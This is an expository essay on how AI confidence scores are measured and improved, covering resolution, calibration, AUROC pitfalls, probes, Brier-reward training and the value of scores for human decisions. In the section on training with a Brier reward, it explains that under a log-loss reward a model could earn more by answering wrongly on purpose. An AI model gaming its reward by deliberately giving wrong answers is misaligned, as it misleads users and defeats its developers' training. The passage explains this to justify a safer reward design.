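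B's resolution comes entirely from scoring the two subjects differently. Someone who asks only about the easy subject sees 0.90 on every answer, and someone who asks only about the hard one sees 0.50. Neither can use the scores to choose which answers to check, so B is as uninformative to them as scorer A.

Pooling can even rank two scorers in the wrong order. Another scorer might give a high score to 60 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones in each subject. Its AUROC would be 0.70 within each subject and overall. B has the higher pooled AUROC, but the other scorer is better for anyone working in a single subject. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), which uses a test with accuracy ranging from about 0.4 to over 0.8 across its parts, warns of such reversals and doesn't use pooled AUROC as a headline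 figure.

A score can separate right answers from wrong ones much better across different questions than between attempts at the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares several attempts by a model at each question. One score, based on the model's logits, had an AUROC of 0.799 when all attempts were pooled, but only 0.583 between attempts at the same question. The pooled figure mostly reflects comparisons between different questions, which made up about 99 per cent of the pairs. AUROC was higher for different questions than for the same question in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score.

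Most tests collect only one answer per question, so they can't compare the scores of right and wrong answers to the same question. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* points out that even a high pooled AUROC from such a test can't show whether the score depends on the answer or only on the question.

Agents work through a task in many steps, and a step may get a high score just because the task is nearly finished. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed attempts at the same task after the same number of steps.

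A score that tracks difficulty can still help a user whose questions vary a lot, because they can save effort by checking only the hard ones. It can't help with choosing among several answers to one question, and it helps less the more alike a user's questions are. An overall figure can also hide large differences between subjects. In Cacioli's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 on MMLU as a whole, but 0.889 on applied and professional subjects and 0.485 in natural science. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the scores would not have helped a chemist tell right answers from wrong ones.

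### Few errors, ties and wrong marks

An accurate model makes few mistakes, so its AUROC is estimated from few wrong answers. Cacioli split MMLU into six subject areas. The median number of errors for one model in one area was 20, and the lowest was two. More than a third of the 95 per cent intervals for AUROC were wider than 0.25, which is about the difference between a mediocre score and an excellent one. When Cacioli divided the questions into random halves, the models' overall AUROCs had a correlation of 0.87 between the halves, but each model's pattern of strong and weak areas had a correlation of only 0.16.

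Sánchez asked each model the same 41 questions three times. The resulting 123 answers per model are weaker evidence than answers to 123 different questions would be.

Tied scores can make an AUROC look more certain than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC of 0.485 in science has a very narrow interval, from 0.470 to 0.497. One would expect these numbers if every wrong answer had the top score and about 3 per cent of the right answers had a lower score. Resampling the same data would then give nearly the same AUROC each time, even if there were very few wrong answers.

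Ties can also raise a score's AUROC without adding information, as happened when isotonic regression gave all of scorer D's answers the same score. In *Pinocchio*, isotonic regression raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.57 to 0.66 for one of the three models.

Mistakes in processing the answers can distort the results more than either. Cacioli's software recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find one in a reply, which happened with 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers. The first version of the study reported an AUROC of 0.530 for that model and described its scores as anomalous. Without the default 50s, the AUROC was 0.800, among the highest in the study.

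Grading errors are harder to spot. A later check of Sánchez's study against its source documents found that two of the 41 questions were defective. Several of the study's conclusions, including the number of confident errors, also depended on how the software graded the answers.

Marking right answers as wrong distorts AUROC more when the model is more accurate. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and its scores separate right from wrong perfectly. If the marker wrongly fails 50 of the right answers at random, half of the 100 answers marked wrong are actually right, and their scores are as high as those of other right answers. The measured AUROC drops from 1 to about 0.75. Even if the model were wrong a quarter of the time, failing one right answer in twenty would lower a perfect AUROC to about 0.93. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, errors can be removed without losing many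 right answers at an AUROC of 0.95, so a test with that rate of marking errors couldn't show that a model had reached this level.

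## What raises resolution, if rescaling does not?

Resolution rises only when a score draws on information that the old score left out. Relabelling can't do this, because it computes the new score from the old one alone. Suppose a scorer has the old score s and another signal x, such as whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. If a new score makes full use of both, then

gain in resolution = average of (accuracy given s and x − accuracy given s)²

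The gain is zero when x only repeats what s already shows, however informative x would be by itself.

In the running example, scorer B gives 0.50 to all 50 answers in group two, and 25 of them are right. If the model answered those 50 questions again, it might repeat 25 of its original answers, 20 of them right, and change the other 25, only 5 of which were right. The original answers could then be scored 0.80 if the model repeated them and 0.20 if it changed them. Each new score is 0.30 away from the old 0.50, and group two is half of all the answers, so B's resolution rises by half of 0.30², or 0.045, from 0.04 to 0.085.

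According to *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020), combining forecasts can improve calibration by averaging out their mistakes, or raise resolution by bringing together different sources of information. More complex calculations on the same evidence may do neither. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and estimate whether the Court had found a violation. Each model gave one probability for the whole case and a score for every paragraph.

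Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, then combined the paragraph scores using several formulas for weighing evidence. AUROC, which here measures how well the scores separate violations from other cases, fell from 0.830 to 0.816 for Claude and from 0.851 to 0.783 for GPT-5.5. ECE rose from 0.16 for Claude and 0.21 for GPT-5.5 to about 0.46 for both. One formula assumed that 90 per cent of cases were violations, as in the training data, but only half of the sample were. Recalibrating with a single parameter removed nearly all of that added calibration error, but it couldn't improve the ranking of cases.

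### Asking again and counting agreement

One attempt at a question doesn't show which other answers the model might have given. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much additional attempts improve uncertainty estimates. They collected ten attempts at each question in 17 question sets, using three open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Each attempt included a stated confidence. The researchers repeatedly drew two, five or eight of the ten attempts at random and calculated agreement, which is the share of drawn attempts that gave the most common answer. They also calculated the average stated confidence of the attempts that gave that answer, and tried the simple mean of the two numbers.

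| Score | Attempts | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other sciences | AUROC, humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 5 | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
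| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With two attempts, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so many answers tie. Agreement becomes a steadily better signal with more attempts, but scoring two attempts with both methods works better than scoring eight with either one alone. The exact weights given to the two methods hardly matter, as long as neither weight is zero.

This is what we would expect from the formula for the gain. Del and colleagues found that agreement and stated confidence ranked answers least alike in mathematics and when there were few attempts, and that combining them helped most in those cases. As the number of attempts grew, the two rankings became more similar and combining them helped less.

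The 0.129 gain in AUROC in mathematics from one attempt to two is probably an overestimate. It averages three sets of questions, one of which, from the AIME competition, has only 60 problems and very wide margins of error. AUROC rose by 0.23 on that set and by 0.07 and 0.09 on the other two. Those two smaller gains are close to the 0.064 gain in the other subjects. Extra attempts can also change which answer is most common, so some of the improvement may come from scoring different answers.

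The main objection to this method is the amount of computing it needs. Each further attempt requires another full chain of reasoning, for which Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens. Going from two attempts to eight quadruples the computing and adds 0.042 to AUROC in mathematics and about 0.02 elsewhere. For most uses, then, a second attempt is a much better use of computing than a third or an eighth.

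### Reading the model's internal state

A *probe*, like the one Alves and Vermeersch trained, is a small predictor that takes a model's internal state as input. This input is usually the numbers that one layer of the model computes for each token, and training the probe doesn't change the model.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested probes on questions about news events, such as which court would hold a particular hearing. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting, then repeated the test on two general models from the GLM family and on competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B. The forecasting rows compare the probe with stated confidence, and the mathematics rows compare it with whichever other score did best on each measure.

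| Model and task | AUROC, probe | AUROC, alternative | ECE, probe | ECE, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasting | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasting | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasting | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B after calibration training, mathematics | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

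On the dedicated forecaster, the probe improved calibration but did not change the ranking. The researchers had chosen this probe from a grid of 36 layers, three designs and seven reading points, using results on the same test questions, so any bias in the comparison favors the probe. Perhaps the forecaster had already learned in training to state most of what a probe could find.

A probe adds more on the GLM models, but part of the apparent gain may come from draft answers or probabilities that often appeared in the models' reasoning, where the probe could detect them. When those cases were excluded, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 on GLM-4.5-Air (95 per cent interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 on GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero.

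The mathematics results are the strongest. Sarfati and colleagues trained the probes on one collection of problems and tested them on harder ones from the AMC and AIME competitions. The probes read the model's state just before it answered. Pooling the two competitions raises every AUROC somewhat, because AIME problems are harder and a score can gain just by separating them from AMC problems. But pooling helps the alternatives too, so it doesn't obviously explain the probes' lead.

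A probe can have a respectable AUROC without assessing the answer. On the forecaster, probes given only the question and the accompanying news articles, before any reasoning, reached about 0.76.

### Reading the whole reasoning trace

A model's written reasoning, or *reasoning trace*, may contain signs of trouble that its final confidence doesn't reflect. Asking the same model to reread the trace seems to uncover few of them. Del and colleagues tried three prompts for this, and in each subject the best prompt's AUROC was within 0.02 of the AUROC from asking for a confidence along with the answer.

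A separate model trained on marked traces does better. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compares more than ten ways of scoring 347,496 traces collected from six open models. Its ETTIN method puts the text of the whole trace through a language encoder, a model that turns text into numbers a predictor can use. A variant, ETTIN-HGA, also uses the trace's division into steps.

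| Method | What it reads | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTIN | Text of the trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| ETTIN-HGA | Text of the trace and its steps | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| Best method using internal states | The model's state at each step | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Token statistics | Token probabilities at each step | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Stated confidence | The model's own number | 0.603 | 0.279 |

These AUROCs are low compared with the 0.88 that Alves and Vermeersch reported, but the test was harder. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the scoring methods on ten collections of questions and tested them on six others, covering medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. They also calculated AUROC within each collection before averaging, so a method could not raise its AUROC simply by assigning lower confidence to the harder collections.

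More complicated methods didn't reliably do better. A network that linked every step of the trace to all the later ones had an AUROC of 0.656, against 0.653 for a much simpler one that read the same internal states in order. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suspect that the amount of information in those states limits performance. Both designs summarised each step in a single state, so a method that read every token might find more information.

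### Training with a Brier reward

The remaining approach changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also had the model state a confidence s and subtracted its squared error from the reward:

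reward = y − (s − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

The average of the first term is the base rate b, and the average of the second is the Brier score. Putting in Murphy's decomposition, and using b − b(1 − b) = b², gives

average reward = b² + resolution − reliability term

Scorer A gets 0.49 on this formula, scorer B gets 0.53, and overconfident scorer C gets 0.481. A model that always states its base rate therefore gets less reward than it could have if it was able to separate its better answers from its worse ones. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that Bröcker's result extends the decomposition to every proper score, so other proper scores reward resolution too.

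Not every scoring rule is safe to add to a reward for right answers. With log loss, a model could earn more by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0. With the Brier reward, an answer whose chance of being right is q earns at most q² on average, so the best answer to give is always the one most likely to be right.

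Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that came with background paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The last column shows the average over six other sets of questions.

| Training and score | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
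| Usual reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Usual reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Brier reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The Brier reward turned a useless stated confidence into a moderately informative one, with almost no loss of accuracy. But most of the fall in the Brier score, from 0.37 to 0.21, came from better calibration. A model that is right 62.1 per cent of the time would score 0.235 if it always stated 62.1 per cent confidence, so only about 0.025 of the fall came from resolution, roughly a tenth of the maximum possible resolution.

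The reward contains no information about a new question, so any information the score gains must come from the model's own processing. In Damani and colleagues' study, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence score. When they had the trained model skip this analysis, its Brier score rose from 0.21 to 0.23 and its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

Training can also stall before the model learns to use such information. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. Before training, the model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 per cent of its responses. Reinforcement learning changes how often the model states each confidence value in proportion to how often it already does, so values that it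 almost never states stay rare. The model mostly shifted its answers among a few high values, which was enough to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy on average.

The proposed fix is to first give the model a round of ordinary training on examples with confidences spread across the whole scale. The target for each example is half the model's success rate on that question, measured over 50 attempts, plus half the mark for that answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 40 per cent of the time, the target is 0.70 for right answers and 0.20 for wrong ones. The average target across all its answers is still 0.40, but the target now differs between right and wrong answers to the same question.

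On eight sets of mathematics questions, the model's AUROC after reinforcement learning was 0.863 with this preparation and 0.824 without it, and its ECE was 0.086 rather than 0.145. The untrained model's AUROC was 0.719, so the reward improved the ranking on these tests even without the preparation, although the curve was flat during training.

### Does better ranking cost calibration?

In the January 2026 benchmark, ETTIN had the best AUROC and ETTIN-HGA had the best ECE. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call this a persistent trade-off and suggest there may be a fundamental tension between the two measures. Their figures are weak evidence for that, because the two methods differ by 0.002 in AUROC and 0.012 in ECE, while the standard deviations across models are 0.03 to 0.04 for AUROC and 0.01 to 0.02 for ECE. The trade-off is clearer on HotpotQA, where token probability had the highest AUROC,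 0.72, but an ECE of 0.36.

Recalibrating afterwards should remove most of such a conflict. Platt scaling with a positive slope would lower the ECE of those token probabilities and keep their AUROC at 0.72. A developer can therefore pick the score that ranks best and recalibrate it later. Berta and colleagues support this order with a proof that, in a simple model, the training setting with the best refinement differs from the one with the best calibration, so a developer who aims for both at once achieves the best of neither.

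The supposed trade-off also rests on assuming a fixed Brier score, in which case a lower reliability term requires a higher refinement term. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, point out that the score need not stay fixed. They found that common calibration methods for image classifiers often reduce refinement, and that training for refinement first and calibration second could improve both, along with accuracy.

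Training can make confidence scores worse at ranking answers, and recalibrating the scores afterwards would not restore the lost ranking. When Wang, Luo and colleagues used only their preparatory training, ECE on unfamiliar subjects fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612.

Recalibration also requires graded answers to the kind of question users will ask. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence still had an ECE of 0.125 on competition mathematics after calibration training and after Sarfati and colleagues had recalibrated it. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions in the January benchmark, for nearly every method, accuracy hardly changed with the score. Recalibrating those scores would move them all towards the base rate, and a doctor using them would learn almost nothing about whether any single answer was correct.

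### Unfamiliar and unpredictable questions

Scores that depend on training tend to lose information when the subject changes. Damani and colleagues repeated their experiment with mathematics as the training subject and tested the results on five sets of other questions:

| Score | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Probe | 0.65 | 0.53 |
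| Brier reward | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Brier reward after preparatory training | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The classifier's scores were among the best on mathematics but little better than guessing elsewhere, presumably because it had learned to recognise wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The Brier reward with preparatory training held up best on the other questions, but the model's accuracy on them fell from 47.8 per cent before any training to 43.8 per cent.

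Transfer is sometimes better than this. The model trained on HotpotQA with the Brier reward ranked its answers almost as well on other questions (AUROC 0.68, against 0.69 on HotpotQA), although its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Sarfati and colleagues' probes also worked well on harder problems, but those were still mathematics. A developer can't tell how well a method will transfer to a new subject without testing it on some marked answers from that subject.

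For other questions, no score can separate right answers from wrong ones, because nothing available to the model predicts the answer. If q is the chance that an answer is right given all the available information, resolution can't exceed the average of (q − b)². When q is 0.50 for every answer in group two, no scorer can do better than scorer B. Asking the model ten more times would show how consistently it makes the same guess, but not whether the guess will come true.

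On forecasting questions, Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86 to 94 per cent of the time when the news articles it received mentioned the answer, and 26 to 33 per cent of the time when they didn't. Sarfati and colleagues also measured how widely a larger version of the model spread its probability over different answers before it began to reason. Its final answers were right 13 per cent of the time in the third of questions with the widest spread, and 56 per cent of the time in the third with the narrowest.

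That spread is an informative score because it identifies the questions on which the model is guessing. It doesn't show which guesses will be right, and reasoning at length barely raised accuracy on those questions. Only 5 per cent of those questions came with articles that contained the answer. Sarfati and colleagues suggest searching for more articles when the spread is wide, which could improve both the answer and its score, but they didn't test this.

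## When should a score change what a user does?

A confidence score is useful only if it sometimes changes what the user does. For example, a user may have to choose between accepting an answer and checking it. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, accepting a right one carries no loss, and a check carries a loss of k and always catches an error. If a check takes six minutes and an undetected error would waste an hour, k is 0.1.

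### Accept or check

A user who believes the score s expects to lose 1 − s by accepting the answer and k by checking it. They should therefore check when

1 − s > k

With k = 0.3, this means checking everything scored below 0.70. At 0.70, the two options are equally good. The table shows what happens in the running example if the user takes each scorer's numbers at face value.

| | Group one (90% right) | Group two (50% right) | Cost per answer |
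|---|---|---|---|
| No score, or scorer A | Either choice costs 0.30 | Either choice costs 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Scorer B | Accept, 0.10 | Check, 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Scorer C | Accept, 0.10 | Accept, 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Scorer D | Check, 0.30 | Accept, 0.50 | 0.40 |

B saves a third of the cost. A score that picked out exactly the 30 wrong answers would reduce the cost to 0.09, so B achieves a little under half of the possible saving.

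*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the *value of information* as how much a signal reduces expected loss when someone makes the best possible use of it, compared with the best they could do without it. By this definition, A's scores are worth nothing and B's are worth 0.10. C's and D's are also worth 0.10, because their best use gives the same result as the best use of B's. A user who has learned that C's 0.80 means 0.50 will check group two, and so will one who has learned that D's scores are reversed.

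Resolution therefore makes a gain possible, and calibration lets a user who takes the scores at face value achieve it. For C at k = 0.3, miscalibration accounts for the difference between 0.30 and 0.20.

A user can learn what C's scores mean fairly quickly. If they graded twenty of the answers that C scored at 0.80, there would be about a 94 per cent chance that fewer than 14 were right, which would suggest that such answers need checking at k = 0.3. But few chatbot users keep a record like this, and with calibrated scores they don't need to.

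A low ECE also limits how much a user can lose by trusting the scores. Miscalibration does harm only when it puts a score on the wrong side of the cut-off, and the loss is then the distance between k and the true chance of an error. Because k lies between the true chance and the stated one, the loss can't be larger than the gap between score and accuracy, and on average it can't be larger than the ECE. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) cites a more general bound by Hu and Wu, which is twice the ECE and covers every decision in which the outcome changes the payoff of any action by at most 1. With a low ECE, then, a user who trusts the numbers gets nearly all the benefit the scores can provide, though A's scores provide none.

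### When an informative score is useless

B's scores don't help every user. The table shows the same calculation for other values of k, again assuming each user takes the scores at face value.

| Cost of a check, k | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C | Scorer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
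| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

B helps only when k is between 0.1 and 0.5. A lawyer who can look up a citation in five minutes, and who would be in serious trouble over an invented one, has a k far below 0.1 and should check even the answers scored at 0.90. Someone who asks for film recommendations may have a k above 0.5 and should check nothing. Neither user should treat the two scores differently. The gain is largest when k equals the overall error rate, 0.3, because a user without scores then has no reason to prefer checking to not checking.

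If checks miss some errors, they have to take less effort to be worthwhile. Someone whose checks catch only three quarters of errors should check when 0.75 × (1 − s) > k. With k = 0.3, they should check only if the chance of an error is above 0.4.

When k is between 0.1 and 0.2, C's inflated scores lead to the same choices as B's, so its miscalibration does the user no harm. At k = 0.25, C is worse than having no score. A user without scores would check everything and lose 0.25 per answer, while a user who trusts C accepts everything and loses 0.30.

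If k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gain from a calibrated score is exactly half its resolution. B's gain rises from zero at k = 0.1 to 0.10 at k = 0.3, then falls back to zero at k = 0.5. Its average over the whole range is 0.02, half of B's resolution of 0.04. Amin and colleagues show that when the loss is squared error, the value of information is the reduction in variance, which is Murphy's resolution when each answer is either right or wrong. The Brier score similarly averages the losses from taking scores at face value. C's Brier score is slightly worse than A's because its losses at some values of k slightly outweigh its gains at others.

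The same calculation works for the firm in Alves and Vermeersch's gating study. With the trained predictor, the firm could accept 62 per cent of answers, of which 5 per cent were wrong. Of the rest, 43 per cent were wrong. If a check costs 0.19 times as much as an error (k = 0.19, the same as the overall error rate), then accepting everything and checking everything both cost 0.19 per answer. Checking only the answers below the cut-off costs about 0.10. This cut-off saves money when k is between 0.05 and 0.43. It would be wrong for a bank where one error costs as much as a hundred checks, because the bank would need the accepted answers to have fewer than one error in a hundred.

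### Scores that are better for every decision

Some comparisons hold for every value of k. For example, B never leads to a higher loss than A. The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision, including those with many options and unequal payoffs. His answer, which began with *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), is now called *Blackwell's ordering*.

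Suppose someone who has B's scores randomly picks a quarter of the answers and swaps 0.90 and 0.50 on them. Three quarters of the answers now marked high come from group one and a quarter from group two, so 80 per cent of them are right. Of those marked low, 60 per cent are right. Relabelling the two marks as 0.80 and 0.60 gives a calibrated but weaker score. Anyone who has B can produce this weaker score and then do whatever its users do, so B must be at least as good as the weaker score for every decision.

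Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one score is at least as good as another for every decision, adding randomness to the first can reproduce the second. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture, adds a third equivalent condition for cases with two outcomes, such as right and wrong. The better score's values must be a *mean-preserving spread* of the other's, meaning they have the same average but are more dispersed. B's 0.90 and 0.50 are such a spread of 0.80 and 0.60, which are in turn a spread of A's 0.70.

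DeGroot and Fienberg order weather forecasters by refinement, which is the same comparison, so the more refined of two calibrated forecasters is at least as useful to every user. Bröcker describes how a forecaster could imitate a rival in practice, by using a long archive of past forecasts to learn how often each of the rival's forecasts accompanied each of their own, then drawing imitations at random with those frequencies.

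If a calibrated score does at least as well as another on accept-or-check decisions at every k, it does at least as well on all decisions. This is because, on a graph of expected payoff against the chance that the answer is right, each action is a straight line. The user's best expected payoff follows whichever line is highest, so it bends upwards where the best action changes. Each bend is equivalent to an accept-or-check decision with its own k.

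Often neither score passes this test, and equal resolution doesn't settle which is better. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two systems that estimate the chance that a blood cell is cancerous. Half of all cells are cancerous, and both systems are perfectly calibrated, with a resolution of 1/12. The first gives 0 to a sixth of the cells, 0.50 to two thirds and 1 to the remaining sixth. The second gives 0.21 to half of the cells and 0.79 to the other half. The doctor intervenes if the chance of cancer is above a threshold t. Intervening gains 1 − t if the cell is cancerous and loses t if it isn't.

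| Threshold | No estimates | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.292 | 0.269 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.144 |

At the lower threshold, the first system is better because it identifies some cells that certainly don't need treatment. The second system's low estimate, 0.21, is just below the threshold, so acting on it saves little. At the higher threshold, the first system leaves the doctor undecided about two thirds of the cells, while the second gives a useful estimate for every cell.

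AUROC has the same limitation. The two systems' AUROCs are 0.778 and 0.789. If the second system's estimates were 0.22 and 0.78, both AUROCs would be 0.778, and each system would still be better at one of the thresholds. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), Blackwell showed that sources of information about two outcomes can be compared by their false alarms and misses, the two kinds of error that the ROC curve plots. One calibrated score is at least as good as another for every decision if its curve is nowhere below the other's. AUROC measures only the area under the curve, and two curves that cross can have the same area.

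Blackwell's ordering compares calibrated scores, but real scores are seldom calibrated. Feng and colleagues therefore compare how well users do when they take each set of scores at face value. By this measure, a miscalibrated score can still be better for everyone than a calibrated one. In one hypothetical example, a forecaster correctly announces 0 or 100 per cent on 99 days out of 100. On the remaining days, it announces 49 per cent when the true chance is 51, or 51 per cent when the true chance is 49. It is still at least as useful for every decision as a calibrated forecaster who always says 50 per cent.

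They also measured the largest advantage one forecaster has over another in any decision whose payoffs are limited as in Hu and Wu's bound. They tested four language models on weather and Bitcoin price forecasts, and when two models were compared, one was usually at least as good as the other for every decision, within a small tolerance. So crossing curves may be less of a problem in practice than in theory, though the tests covered only a few models and tasks.

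In the same tests, several common recalibration methods lowered ECE but, on a substantial share of the tasks, made the forecasts less useful for some decisions. The running example shows one way this can happen. A user with k = 0.15 who trusts C loses 0.125 per answer. Merging C's two scores into one score of 0.70 lowers the ECE to zero but raises that user's loss to 0.15 per answer. Feng and colleagues reduced this harm by adding a penalty for lost usefulness when fitting temperature scaling and similar methods.

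### What the user already knows

All these calculations assume that the user knows nothing about an answer except its score. Suppose group one is history questions and group two is tax questions, and the user already knows the model is weak on tax. At k = 0.3, this user accepts the history answers and checks the tax answers even without scores, for an expected loss of 0.20. B's scores would add nothing to what this user already knows.

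Amin and colleagues define a signal's *marginal value* as the value of the signal and the user's knowledge together, minus the value of the user's knowledge alone. Ranking signals by marginal value can reverse Blackwell's ordering for a given user. For example, another calibrated score might have values of 0.80 and 0.60, each on half of the answers in both groups. History answers are right 90 per cent of the time at either value, but tax answers are right 70 per cent of the time at 0.80 and 30 per cent at 0.60. Taken alone, this score is worse than B. At k = 0.4, it is worth nothing to a user who can't tell the subjects apart, while B is worth 0.05. For a user who knows the subjects, B is worth nothing and this score is worth 0.025, because it shows which tax answers to accept.

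A signal can also be worth more combined with the user's knowledge than alone. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people, and their errors are independent. The chance of disease is 6.5 per cent after one flag and 83.1 per cent after both. If treatment makes sense only above 50 per cent, one flag would not change what the doctor does, but both together would.

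How much an AI system adds depends on how far its evidence overlaps with the user's. In Amin and colleagues' model, the human and the AI each average a set of clues from a common pool, and the *overlap coefficient* is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. For someone who combines their own judgment with the AI's perfectly, the AI's marginal value falls as the overlap or their own expertise increases. The model also implies that a more capable AI can be just as redundant, because the overlap stays about the same if the AI picks up new clues at random from those it has access to. That would change if developers gave it a new kind of evidence, such as sensor readings.

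Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested whether marginal value predicts how much an AI helps. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with a prediction from one of two AI models. The two models were about equally accurate, but one also used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. In theory, this model could lower the average error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best use of people's own guesses, and the other by 2.0.

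The errors fell by 6.24 points with the first model and 5.96 with the second. The first model helped more, as predicted, but the difference is small and the 95 per cent intervals overlap. When the researchers also showed people an explanation and highlighted the features through which the AI added information, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points. The models gave price predictions rather than confidence scores, and the researchers designed the two models to differ. Even so, extra information seems to help more when people can see which features it comes from.

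In Amin and colleagues' equation, the actual gain from a signal equals the possible gain (its marginal value) minus a penalty for using the signal badly. One such mistake is *correlation neglect*, in which people treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even though both rest on the same evidence.

The user who knows which questions concern tax could make this mistake with B's scores. They already give history answers a 0.90 chance of being right. If they treat B's 0.90 as separate evidence, their estimate rises to about 0.97, and the same mistake lowers their estimate for tax answers from 0.50 to 0.30. At k = 0.3, their choices stay the same. At k = 0.06, they stop checking history answers that they should check, and their cost rises from 0.06 to 0.08 per answer. At k = 0.6, they start checking tax answers that aren't worth checking, and their cost rises from 0.30 to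 0.35. In these last two cases, the user would do better without B's scores, even though the scores are calibrated and informative.

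## Do people decide better when they see informative scores?

In experiments, people decide better when an AI's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. But they miss part of the possible gain, and the gain is only a few percentage points when the scores separate answers as well as current models' scores do. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that varied how informative the scores were while keeping the AI's accuracy the same.

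### Equal accuracy, different scores

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) recruited 110 people online and showed each person 100 three-second animations of moving dots in four colours. One colour had 150 dots and the others had 100 each, and people had to pick the most common colour. They first gave their own answer and rated their confidence. They then saw the answer and confidence of a simulated AI assistant and could change their minds. At the end of each trial they learned the right answer.

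Each person worked with one of five assistants, whose accuracy and AUROC Li and Steyvers had fixed in advance. Four assistants were right 66 per cent of the time, often enough to be useful but not so often that people would follow them blindly. The fifth was right only 55 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone, but its confidence scores separated its correct answers from its mistakes almost perfectly.

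The last column below, calculated from Li and Steyvers's formula, is for someone who is right 55 per cent of the time when deciding alone and who uses the scores perfectly.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
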